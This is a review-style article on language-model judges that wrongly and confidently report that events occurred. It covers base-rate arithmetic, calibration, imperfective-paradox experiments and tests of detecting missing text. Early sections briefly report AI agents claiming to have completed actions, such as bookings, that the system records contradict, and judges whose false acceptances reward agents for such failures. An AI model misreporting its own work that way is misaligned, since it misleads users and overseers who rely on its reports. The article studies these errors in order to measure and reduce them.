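# Confident false positives from language models judging whether an event occurred in a conversation

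## The question put to the model and how its errors are counted

A large language model can act as a judge by reading a conversation or other record and deciding something about it. People often use judges to answer event questions, which are about whether a particular thing took place, such as whether a call-centre agent checked a caller's identity or whether a software assistant cancelled an order. A judge makes a false positive when it answers yes but the event never took place. Many judges also attach a probability to each answer. A false positive is harder to catch when the judge gives it a high probability, because whoever relies on the judge has little reason to check the answer.

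In an invented conversation, a user wants help updating the software on a phone, and an assistant replies that the user should back up the phone, install the update and restart. The user answers "ok, will do" and later writes that the update is installed. Nobody mentions the backup again. A judge reads the whole exchange and is asked "Did the user back up the phone?" It answers yes, with 95% confidence.

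Nothing in the conversation supports that answer. It helps to distinguish the event from the instruction, any claim about it, and the evidence for it. The event is the backup, a copy of the phone's data that either exists or does not. The instruction is the assistant's sentence telling the user to make the copy, and the user's "ok, will do" is only a promise to follow it. A claim would be a statement by the user that the backup is done. The user made such a claim about the update but not about the backup. Evidence is whatever bears on whether the event took place, and its strength varies. A user's claim is some evidence, an entry in the backup service's log is much better, and word that the update was installed is weak evidence of a backup, because people skip steps.

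Claims need particular care when the speaker is an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks by calling software tools. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims completion but the system record shows otherwise. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instructs its judge to flag any agent that claims a real-world action, such as a booking or a cancellation, without a matching successful tool call earlier in the conversation.

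Other instructions make the distinction less clear. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) lists criteria for judging whether the agent resolved the customer's issue, and one is that the customer acknowledges the resolution with a word such as "okay" or "thanks". Under that criterion, "okay" is a sign that the problem is resolved, but in the phone conversation the user says it before doing anything.

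An event question about a conversation can have one of three correct answers: the event happened, it did not happen, or the conversation does not say. If the user had written "skipped the backup, no time", the answer would be no. As written, the conversation does not say, and a judge that reports this is abstaining. Researchers on event factuality, the study of how texts present events as real, possible or unreal, have long allowed for this third answer. *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) quotes FactBank, a 2009 collection of annotated texts, which defines factuality by how far the relevant sources commit themselves to an event. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) sorts 112,276 events into five classes: certain, possible, possibly not, certainly not, and undetermined by the context. Its annotators had to use the text alone, without outside knowledge.

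The annotation rules in *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) nearly settle the phone case. An event is labeled "unknown" if it is in the future and the text doesn't indicate how probable it is, or if the author reports it without committing to whether it happened. "Ok, will do" describes a future event, and a user who wrote "my son says he backed it up" would be relaying a report.

How often "the conversation does not say" is the right answer varies widely between datasets. Li and colleagues found only 323 undetermined events in their own data, about 0.3%, but counted 4,619 among FactBank's 13,460 events. A judge tested on their newer dataset could never give that answer and still lose almost no overall accuracy.

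An event's absence from a transcript sometimes shows that it did not happen. A complete transcript contains everything a call-centre agent said, so if it contains no legal notice, the agent did not read one out. A phone backup happens outside the conversation, so its absence from the transcript does not show whether it happened. Some steps do not apply to every case. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a test built on calls about patients' insurance cover, marks the later drug checks "NA" when no patient record is found during the call.

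Many event questions still offer only two options. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) asked models 2,938 questions about whether an agent on a service call carried out a given step, and allowed only Yes or No. That is defensible for things an agent says on the call, but for the phone backup, "No" would have to cover both a step the user skipped and a step nobody mentioned. Anthropic advises letting the judge avoid a forced answer, for example by instructing it to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information.

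Scoring a judge requires a reference label, the answer that the scorer takes as true. The label may come from a system record, a human reviewer or the design of the test. If the question is whether a backup happened, the judge's yes is a false positive when the phone's log shows no backup. When the log shows one, the yes is correct, though the judge had no grounds for it. If the question is whether the conversation reports a backup, the label is no whatever the log contains. The label must be the answer to the question the judge received, but sometimes it isn't. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer repeated one particular false claim, while the judge was asked to flag any factual error. Reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms and found none that were genuine. The judge had caught a different error in 22, the label was wrong in two, and one was unclear.

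### Where judges answer such questions

The most developed use of model judges is grading agents. A program can sometimes check the final state of a system directly, but somebody has to write that check for every task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* that tests of phone-operating agents increasingly rely on model judges instead. The same judges also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. A judge that accepts a failed attempt therefore helps train the agent to fail in that way again.

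Companies use model judges to check service calls, with questions based on the steps that an agent should have carried out. Medical schools are trying them on clinical interviews. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, models and two clinical educators marked the same transcripts of Japanese practical examinations on a six-point scale rather than yes or no. *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* applies a rubric of 48 yes/no items to the medical record that a student writes after interviewing a simulated patient. Because the record is the student's own account, it shows what the student wrote down but not necessarily what the student asked.

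When a model guides someone through a procedure, it has to judge whether a step has ended while the task is still going on. *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) trains models on first-person video of people cooking, assembling and repairing things. The model has to stay silent until the current step has ended and then give the next instruction. If an assistant guiding a phone update wrongly judged that the backup was finished, it would send the user on to the update with nothing saved.

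### Error rates and the mix of cases

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 conversations, and the step in question took place in 900 of them, a base rate of 90%. The judge correctly answers yes for 855 of the 900 (95%) and wrongly answers no for the other 45. It also answers yes for 60 of the 100 conversations without the step (60%), which are false positives, and correctly answers no for the other 40.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. Precision, the share of yes answers that are right, is 855 out of 915, or 93.4%. Both figures are high even though the judge wrongly answered yes for 60 of the 100 conversations in which the step was missing. Presumably the judge was run to find those conversations. A program that answered yes every time would be slightly more accurate, at 90%.

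Two other measures reveal the problem. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the event in which the judge says it occurred, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The true-negative rate, also called specificity, is the share of these cases that the judge correctly rejects, here 40%, so the two rates always add up to 100%. The true-positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of cases with the event that the judge correctly identifies, which is 95% for this judge.

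Given 500 conversations with the step and 500 without, the same judge accepts 475 of the former and 300 of the latter. Accuracy drops to 67.5% and precision to 61.3%, although the judge accepts each kind of conversation at the same rate as before. The table adds a set in which the step is rare.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Share of yes answers | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
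| 90% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 91.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 61.3% | 77.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 15.0% | 63.5% | 60% |

Real judges can behave much like this one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would still be right about 91% of the time. The models were judging code feedback rather than conversations, but the same arithmetic applies.

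Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by a measure that ignores the base rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Youden's J, which ranks judges identically, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The invented judge has a balanced accuracy of 67.5% and a J of 0.35 in every row of the table. J suits their purpose, which is to compare how often different AI models show some behaviour. If the step occurs in 90% of one model's conversations and 50% of another's, this judge will report 91.5% and 77.5%, so the 40-point gap shrinks to 14 points, which is 0.35 times 40. J is less useful to someone worried about false positives, because it doesn't separate them from false negatives. A judge that caught 95% of missing steps but recognised only 40% of completed ones would have the same J,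 but would be prone to false negatives instead.

The share of yes answers is itself a common thing to report, as an estimate of how often the step occurred. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how it goes wrong. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. The expected share of yes answers is

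*y* = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

At a base rate of 90%, this gives *y* = 0.915, which is so close to the true rate that the judge seems accurate, because the 60 false positives and 45 false negatives nearly cancel. At a base rate of 10%, it gives 0.635. If *s* and *f* are known from a human-labeled sample, the base rate can be recovered as *b* = (*y* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The divisor is Youden's J, which is smaller for a weaker judge, so errors in the measured rates have a larger effect on the estimate.

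A judge's *s* and *f* can change with the material it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions and estimated its J at 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When the question is whether an event occurred, a judge may similarly reject every conversation that never mentions backups and accept most of those in which someone promises one. A false-positive rate therefore means little without a description of the cases used to measure it.

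### Confidence

Stated confidence is the probability or rating that a model gives for its own answer, like the 95% in the phone example. Some systems have the model write the number in its reply. Others, including the decision models that Laskar and colleagues tested, return a probability for each permitted answer directly.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Advani, for example, turns each judge's answer into a score for the likelihood that the agent's run is a false success. A "completed" with confidence 0.95 becomes 0.05, and a "not completed" with confidence 0.95 stays at 0.95.

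A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases. A judge whose scores all fall between 0.90 and 0.99 could rank every case perfectly and still be badly overconfident.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the invented judge attaches 95% confidence to every yes. In the first set of 1,000 conversations, 93.4% of its yes answers are right, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though it wrongly says yes in 60 of the 100 conversations where the step is missing. In the evenly divided set, only 61.3% of its yes answers are right, so its stated confidence is more than 30 points too high. Good calibration on a set where nearly everyone completed the step is therefore weak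 evidence that the judge's confidence is reliable when someone did not.

### Which answer counts as positive

Papers differ in what they call a positive, so the same error can be a false positive in one paper and a false negative in another. Wang and colleagues count a successful run by the agent as a positive, so a false positive is a failure that the judge accepted. Jain and colleagues likewise count valid output as positive. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured the share of real defects caught by the judge built into a food-ordering agent. They count defects as positives, so a failure that the judge misses is a false negative. *CompliBench* (2026), a test of judges on call-centre rules, also treats a violation as the positive, giving it the label 1.

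The invented judge's scores depend heavily on which outcome counts as positive. With the completed step as the positive, its precision is 93.4% and its recall is 95%. With the missing step as the positive, the same 1,000 answers give a recall of 40% and a precision of 47.1%, since only 40 of its 85 refusals are right. Collot and colleagues point out that switching the labels only swaps the true-positive and true-negative rates, but it changes precision into a different quantity that can't be calculated from the original precision alone. So if a paper counts defects as positives and reports low recall, its judge has a high false-positive rate on the question of whether the agent did the job properly.

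## Experiments on unfinished actions

A single sentence can produce this kind of error. Suppose the user in the phone conversation had written "I was backing up the phone when you messaged". The backup was in progress and may not have finished, but a reader can easily conclude that the copy exists. Linguists have studied such sentences for decades and can say quite precisely what each one establishes. These sentences are good test material because the correct answer can be determined from the wording alone.

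### The imperfective paradox

If a carpenter was building a gazebo, he did not necessarily build one. He may have run out of money with only the posts up. But if a boy was running in the park, he ran in the park, however soon he stopped. Both sentences have the same grammar, so the difference must come from the kind of action. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox, after the imperfective, which presents an action as under way ("was building") instead of as a completed whole ("built").

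In 1957 the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs into four classes. States, such as knowing something, simply hold. Activities, such as running, have no built-in end. Accomplishments, such as building a gazebo, take time and lead to an end point. Achievements, such as reaching a summit, happen in an instant. A boy who has been running for a minute has already run, but someone building a gazebo has not built one until it is finished.

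Zucchi shows why this is a problem for theories of meaning. A simple theory would count "Mozart was finishing the Requiem" as true at a given time if that time falls within a longer interval in which Mozart finishes it. The sentence would then imply that he finished it at some point, which he did not. The best-known solution comes from Dowty (1977), in *Toward a semantic analysis of verb aspect and the English 'imperfective' progressive*, and from a book he published two years later. As Portner (1998) explains it in *The progressive in modal semantics*, Dowty considers "inertia worlds", the possible courses of events in which whatever is going on continues normally. "The carpenter was building a gazebo" is true if he finishes it in all of those worlds. The real world may not be one of them, because a storm or bankruptcy could stop him. On this account, the sentence conveys that finishing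 was the normal outcome, and a reader could easily go from there to believing that he finished.

### Seven small models

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) introduces a test called ImperfectiveNLI. It uses 100 verbs for actions with an end point ("tasks") and 100 for actions without one ("activities"). Each verb appears once with an interruption and once without, which gives 400 items in four conditions.

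| Condition | Premise | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open task | The carpenter was building a gazebo | The carpenter built a gazebo | Unknown |
| Interrupted task | The same, but a storm destroyed the frame | The carpenter built a gazebo | False |
| Open activity | The athletes were running on the track | The athletes ran on the track | True |
| Interrupted activity | The same, but it started to hail | The athletes ran on the track | True |

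Ma and Miyao drafted the sentences with Google's Gemini and checked them by hand. Three native speakers then rated the sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity, giving an average score of 4.5 out of 5. The raters did not judge the answers treated as correct, which come from linguistic theory.

Seven open-weight chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters took the test. The basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician, use only the text and answer "True", "False" or "Unknown". The main measure is what Ma and Miyao call the teleological bias rate, from the Greek word for a goal. For a condition *G*,

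*TBR*(*G*) = (items in *G* answered "True") / (all items in *G*).

They compute it only for the two task conditions, where "true" is always wrong. Such an answer is a false completion, which is a false positive on whether the text reports a finished task.

| Model | Open task: "true" | Interrupted task: "true" | Interrupted task: "unknown" | Interrupted task: "false" (correct) | Open activity: "true" (correct) |
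|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 51% | 2% | 47% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 46% | 17% | 37% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 55% | 25% | 20% | 97% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98% | 57% | 8% | 35% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100% | 47% | 49% | 4% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 50% | 47% | 3% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 97% | 75% | 11% | 14% | 100% |

Six of the seven models reported completion for 94 to 100% of the open tasks, and Qwen2.5 did so for 53%. When the text described an interruption, the models still answered "true" in 46 to 75% of cases. Qwen2.5's rate was about the same with or without the interruption.

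Answering "unknown" for an interrupted task is also wrong under the official labels, but it is a milder error than answering "true", because a judge that answers "unknown" can pass the case to a person, whereas "true" closes it. "Unknown" is arguably defensible here, since the carpenter may have started again after the storm. Llama and Gemma reported a false completion almost equally often. Llama got 47% of these items right and Gemma only 3%, almost entirely because Gemma answered "unknown" more often.

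### Fewer false completions, more rejected truths

Ma and Miyao tried three further prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. The definition prompt states the linguistic rule that "was building" does not imply completion, but "was running" does imply that running occurred. The step-by-step prompt has the model consider, before answering, whether the action has an end point and whether it reached that point. The counterfactual prompt has the model first list three ways the action could take place without the result.

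| Prompt | Open task: "true" | Open activity: "true" (correct) | Interrupted task: "true" | Interrupted task: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 98% | 98% | 51% | 2% |
| Definition | 45% | 99% | 35% | 5% |
| Step-by-step | 33% | 65% | 10% | 75% |
| Counterfactual | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% |

Under the counterfactual prompt, Llama made no false completions because it never answered "true", even for the interrupted activities. The prompt is partly responsible. Athletes cannot run on a track without having run on it, so a model that follows the instruction to name three ways this could happen has to invent them. The step-by-step prompt also lowered false completions, but the model stopped accepting a third of the open activities. One response described the athletes' running as "ongoing or at least not explicitly completed". The step-by-step prompt encourages such reasoning because it includes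 a question about whether the action was completed, and running can take place without being completed.

The definition prompt did better. It more than halved Llama's false completions on open tasks and did not worsen its results on activities. However, Llama now made the opposite error on 19% of the open tasks, answering "false".

Ma and Miyao summarise each result by subtracting the false-completion rate on open tasks from the accuracy on open activities. This is Youden's J again, with activities as the positives and open tasks as the negatives. Averaged over the seven models, it is 0.08 for the basic prompt, 0.32 for the definition, 0.27 for step-by-step and 0.03 for the counterfactual prompt. So the definition and step-by-step prompts helped the typical model tell the two kinds of sentence apart, while the counterfactual prompt mostly switched it from giving one answer for both kinds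 to giving the other answer for both. But even with the definition prompt, Mistral still reported completion for 94% of open tasks, and DeepSeek for all of them.

The only direct follow-up, *From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (Jhang, 2026), tested Qwen3-8B on 80 items in each of the four conditions. Under four prompts with the same labels as Ma and Miyao's, the model's accuracy on open tasks was 16, 89, 100 and 100%, while its accuracy on open activities was 100, 75, 9 and 2.5%. The trade-off therefore extends beyond the original seven models. When the model reasoned step by step about a related set of 80 activity sentences, it accepted that the activity had taken place in only two cases, but in 31 when the text added that something interrupted it, even though an interruption can't make an activity more real. Jhang suggests that mentioning an interruption presupposes that the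 activity was already going on.

### Stated confidence and the wording of the question

Jhang also had Qwen3-8B state a probability instead of choosing a label. For open tasks the average was 94%, and the model gave 95% or more in 89% of the cases. For open activities, where the conclusion does follow, the average was 98%. A user who trusted only high-confidence answers would still have accepted most of the false completions. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) cites earlier work in which models trained to recognise whether a phrase has an end point were also highly confident whether or not they were right.

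The 94% figure is less clearly a mistake. Most people who start building a gazebo may well finish it, and a probability can reflect that, unlike a strictly logical answer of "true". Nobody can check whether these probabilities are calibrated, because the carpenter is fictional. The model's average of 64% for the interrupted tasks is harder to justify.

Averaging five estimates written by the model cut the share of open tasks rated 95% or above to about 1%. It also lowered the average estimate for valid activities to 84%, still close to the 74% for open tasks. In smaller runs on four other models, the averaged estimates were sometimes lower and sometimes higher than a single estimate made after reasoning.

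The wording of the conclusion had a larger effect. In Mandarin, the particle *-le* can simply mark that an event took place, whereas a verb compound can state that the event reached its result. For open tasks, Qwen3-8B gave the *-le* version 99% on average and the explicit-result version 77%. For interrupted tasks, it gave them 85% and 3%. The model clearly accounted for the interruption when the conclusion stated what completion meant. On open tasks, five other models also gave the *-le* version higher figures, by 24 to 45 points.

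Many English verbs in the simple past similarly leave open whether the action was finished, so "Did the backup finish?" is probably a safer event question than "Did the user back up the phone?" The answer format also matters. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 77% for the 48 open tasks, but when asked for a label instead of a number, it answered "unknown" for all 48, based on the same sentences.

### Human readers

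Ordinary readers often disagree with the linguists' labels. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, surveyed 108 native English speakers about 50 short phrases. Participants answered questions such as whether "I boiled an egg" is necessarily true if "I was boiling an egg" is true, using a slider that ran from a certain no to a certain yes. Theory predicts no for the 30 phrases with an end point, but participants leaned clearly towards no on only four: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. They leaned towards yes on 14 and were split on the other 12. One participant described considering how likely the person was to finish, which would explain why people readily accepted that somebody who was eating a strawberry ate it, but not that somebody who was writing a novel wrote it.

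A second survey in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (Pruś, Steedman and Lopez, 2025) added interruptions, such as a bird taking the strawberry from the person eating it. Answers moved toward no for nearly all the achievements but for only about half of the accomplishments. For some accomplishments, such as the novel, answers were already close to no. Participants were still divided over whether someone who gave up before the last chapter "read a book", perhaps because one can also read a book for an afternoon without finishing it. The case of a person who throws away a rotten orange while peeling it also remained disputed, since the person may have finished peeling it first.

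Some of what ImperfectiveNLI counts as error may therefore be ordinary human reading. Its verbs include many short chores, such as slicing, mopping and peeling, and Ma and Miyao collected no human answers for comparison. That weakens the 94 to 100% figures as evidence of a failure specific to models. Judging whether a step was completed still requires evidence of completion, though, and a person who assumed it would also be wrong to report it as fact.

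*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 16 short stories that linguists had already tested on human readers. A story might mention that Lena "was running" downstairs, and the reader then judged whether the phrase "Lena not downstairs" was true. People gave the expected answer, true, 71% of the time, and seven models averaged 18%. For "Lena downstairs", the expected answer was false, and people gave it 61% of the time and the models 35%. When the story used "ran" instead, the models did about as well as people.

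These labels are stricter than Ma and Miyao's because an unfinished run is labeled as not having reached the bottom. An answer of "can't decide" also counted as wrong. But people and models were scored against the same labels, and the gap between them is large. The gap persisted when the researchers removed the story and left only the critical sentence.

### Does an expectation of success explain the error?

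Ma and Miyao think that models expect goal-directed actions to succeed, and that this expectation overrides the text. They attribute it to training data, in which writers tend to mention a goal when the outcome matters and so often imply that somebody reached it. They also mention that the model may answer "true" because the conclusion repeats the premise almost word for word. *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar weakness in earlier language models, which recognised end points mainly where explicit words marked them. A general tendency to answer yes, which models show on many other questions, would produce the same false positives.

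Simpler explanations account for the results on the open sentences equally well. Six of the seven models accepted tasks and activities at nearly the same rate, although an activity has no goal to expect. On the interrupted sentences, models accepted 85 to 98% of activities but only 46 to 75% of tasks. Word repetition was similar in both, so the models were not just matching words. However, the interruptions also differ. The hail leaves the athletes' run intact, while the storm wrecks the frame, so the task sentences contain a much stronger hint that "true" is wrong.

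Ma and Miyao also compared types of task. Average accuracy on interrupted tasks was 46% for motion toward a goal ("cross"), 30% for consumption ("eat"), 21% for changes of state ("repair") and 18% for creation ("build"). They suggest that the thought of an object coming into existence is especially hard for a model to suppress. But the test has only eight motion verbs, so one item changes a model's score on them by 12.5 points, and these accuracies don't distinguish "unknown" answers from "true" ones. The ranking is also odd if models expect success where it is likely, because people often abandon houses and novels. The human participants had no trouble refusing to infer that a novel was finished.

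The strongest support for the expectation account comes from another model, GPT-4, which Pruś and colleagues tested on each phrase 100 times at each of three randomness settings. Without an interruption, GPT-4 answered yes 94% of the time for eating a strawberry and 5% for eating a three-course meal. The figures were 74% for walking up a step and 4% for walking up a mountain, and 52% for reading a headline and 0% for reading a book. An estimate of how likely people are to finish each action can produce these differences. Word matching or a general lean toward yes cannot, because the phrases in each pair share a verb and repeat the premise equally. The fit is imperfect, as GPT-4 always answered no for drawing a circle but sometimes answered yes for drawing a diagram.

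When the sentence described an interruption, however, GPT-4 answered yes less than 5% of the time for 19 of the 20 accomplishments. The exception was reading a book, where the rate of yes answers rose from 0% to 85% when the speaker gave up before the last chapter. GPT-4 generally seems to have relied on its expectations when the sentence didn't say whether the action was finished. Overriding an explicit statement is a separate and more serious failure, and the evidence for it comes from much smaller models.

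Ma and Miyao also argue that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" internally and lose it only when they produce an answer. To test this, they measured the similarity of BERT's internal representations of the two forms. BERT is older and much smaller than the seven models they tested for errors, and was not one of them. The two forms were slightly more similar for motion verbs (median about 0.78) than for creation verbs (about 0.75), although the tested models made fewer errors on motion verbs. Across the four verb types, the correlation between similarity and false completions was −0.93 (p = 0.07). Four data points from a different model can't show where the error arises in Llama or Qwen, and BERT could separate "was building" from "built" just because they are different words.

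### Larger and newer models

Larger models appear to do better, though not consistently. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of false completions on open tasks was 100% at 1.5 billion parameters, 53% at 7 billion, 61% at 14 billion, 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. Ma and Miyao call the improvement monotonic, but the 14-billion model did worse than the 7-billion one, and the 72-billion model did worse than the 32-billion one. The 32-billion model still accepted 92% of the open activities, so its gain did not come from blanket caution. Interrupted tasks remained difficult, with the 32-billion model getting 53% right and the 72-billion model 43%. The published figures for these two sizes do not separate false completions from answers of "unknown".

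In the story experiment, by contrast, de Langis and colleagues found that larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones on the questions about unfinished actions. The models they tested ranged from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on the frontier models of 2026. Jhang's additional runs are the closest in date, but they cover small and mid-sized models such as GPT-4o-mini and an open model of 120 billion parameters. They use 20 groups of sentences per experiment and don't include the full open-task comparison on a leading system. GPT-4's near-perfect handling of interruptions in 2025 suggests that current frontier models would score far better than the original seven on interrupted tasks, but its 94% for the strawberry gives less reason for confidence about sentences that stop before the end.

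## Experiments with missing text and with questions about things never said

The sentences in the last section all mention the action in question, so the model only has to decide whether it was finished. In the phone conversation, nobody reports a backup, so to answer correctly the model has to notice that the report is missing.

One passage can prove that an event occurred. If a call-centre agent reads out a legal notice in turn 40, a judge that finds turn 40 can answer yes and ignore the rest of the call. To establish that the agent never read it out, the judge has to check every turn. A person can likewise check a yes by reading the passage behind it, but has to reread the whole call to check a no.

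Length therefore works against the judge when the event is missing. Suppose a judge goes through a conversation turn by turn, answers yes as soon as one turn seems to match, and mistakes an irrelevant turn for a match with probability *e*. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of a false positive over *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one error is about 10% for 20 turns and 63% for 200. Language models don't judge each turn separately like this, and their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. But a longer conversation contains more passages that resemble the event, and the judge has to reject each one.

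### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, ran the first systematic test of whether models notice missing text. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then gave each model the original and the shortened version together. For the poems, the prompt described a student reciting from memory and asked which lines the student had missed. The inputs averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which is short by current standards.

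The score is micro-F1, which combines recall (the share of deleted lines that the model lists) with precision (the share of listed lines that are missing). Recall alone would be useless, because a model could get 100% by copying out the whole poem. The table shows some of the results for the 14 models, two of which ran both with and without extra reasoning.

| Model | Average | Number sequences | Poems | Code changes |
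|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2% | 95.4% | 87.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 85.2% | 79.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6% | 96.0% | 72.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 91.4% | 73.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 57.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 58.7% | 32.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 45.0% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
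| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 21.9% | 4.9% | 17.3% |

The best average score was 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on code, although a short program that compares the two versions line by line could solve the whole test.

Models were far better at finding inserted lines than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and code, three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The researchers reported an average drop of 56.9% from finding insertions to finding deletions. Some of that drop may come from the choice of insertions, since a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a code file, while a deleted line of verse leaves ordinary verse on either side.

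Extra reasoning raised scores by 7.9% on average, with gains of 7.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for Claude. It used about 8,000 more tokens per item, which is more than the input contained. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing out the document again to find the gaps.

Scores were also lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a high deletion rate produces runs of consecutive missing lines, which a model can copy out without interruption. The base rate probably contributes too. A model that finds every deleted line but wrongly adds five others has a precision of 91% when 50 lines are missing and 50% when five are. The result is discouraging for anyone using a model to check whether a single step of a procedure was skipped.

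### The attention hypothesis

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which process text through a mechanism called attention. At each position, the model computes a query, compares it with the key at each visible position, and draws information from the positions whose keys match best. Fu and colleagues propose that deletions are hard to find because a missing line has no key for a query to match.

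To test this, they marked each gap with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" or a row of ten underscores. Scores rose by a relative 35.7% on average across three models and both placeholders. With the more effective placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 66.9% to 83.3%, Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%, and GPT-4.1 mini from 35.5% to 52.1%.

The improvement fits the hypothesis, but it also fits simpler explanations. A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows how many lines are missing and where. The model then only has to look up the missing lines in the original, which would be easier for a person too. The results on number sequences are harder for the hypothesis to explain. Claude scored 91.4% on them without placeholders, even though a deleted number has no key in the shortened version either. Every deleted line also still appears in the original,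 where the model can attend to it, so the difficulty may be in comparing two long texts. Fu and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and they present the idea as an initial hypothesis.

### Later work on omissions

Newer scores on this test are scarce. *Croissant Tasks* (May 2026), a paper on a format for describing evaluations, reran *AbsenceBench* after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been discontinued. On 887 code changes with an average of 3.8 missing lines, the answers listed 13.1 lines per example with the original prompt and 26.1 with a more generic one. The answers to the generic prompt included 92.6% of the missing lines, and those to the original prompt included almost all of them, judging by the published counts. But the same counts imply that only about 29% of the lines listed with the original prompt were really missing, and 13% of those listed with the generic one.

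The two errors in the listing task correspond to opposite errors on an event question. A model that overlooks a deleted line has treated it as present, which is like a false positive, while a model that lists a line still in the text has treated it as missing, which is like a false negative. F1 combines the two, so a low score does not show that a model tends to accept things that never happened. In the rerun, nearly all the errors were lines listed as missing that were still in the text.

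Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a task closer to a judge's usual work. Hospitals and clinics use AI scribes to draft notes of medical consultations, and a judge then checks the note against the transcript and flags problems. Fox, who works at the AI evaluation company Composo, and his colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one error. The copy omitted a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in 202.

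Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its accurate twin, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. When a judge was given a single note, as it would be in practice, no design flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones. Rewording the prompt, optimising it automatically and taking votes changed how readily the judges flagged notes overall, but didn't make them usefully better at distinguishing incomplete notes from complete ones. Omissions may not be inherently harder to spot, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

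The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note, but they still missed most omissions. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar gap in reviews of answer keys, such as lists of acceptable synonyms. Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at catching a wrong entry than a missing one. When two entries were missing, the models recovered only 10 to 15% of them, although they proposed about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. GPT-5.1 was only about 1.4 to 1.5 times better at catching wrong entries, but the paper attributes the smaller gap to the model adding entries more readily,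 not to it being better at finding the right ones.

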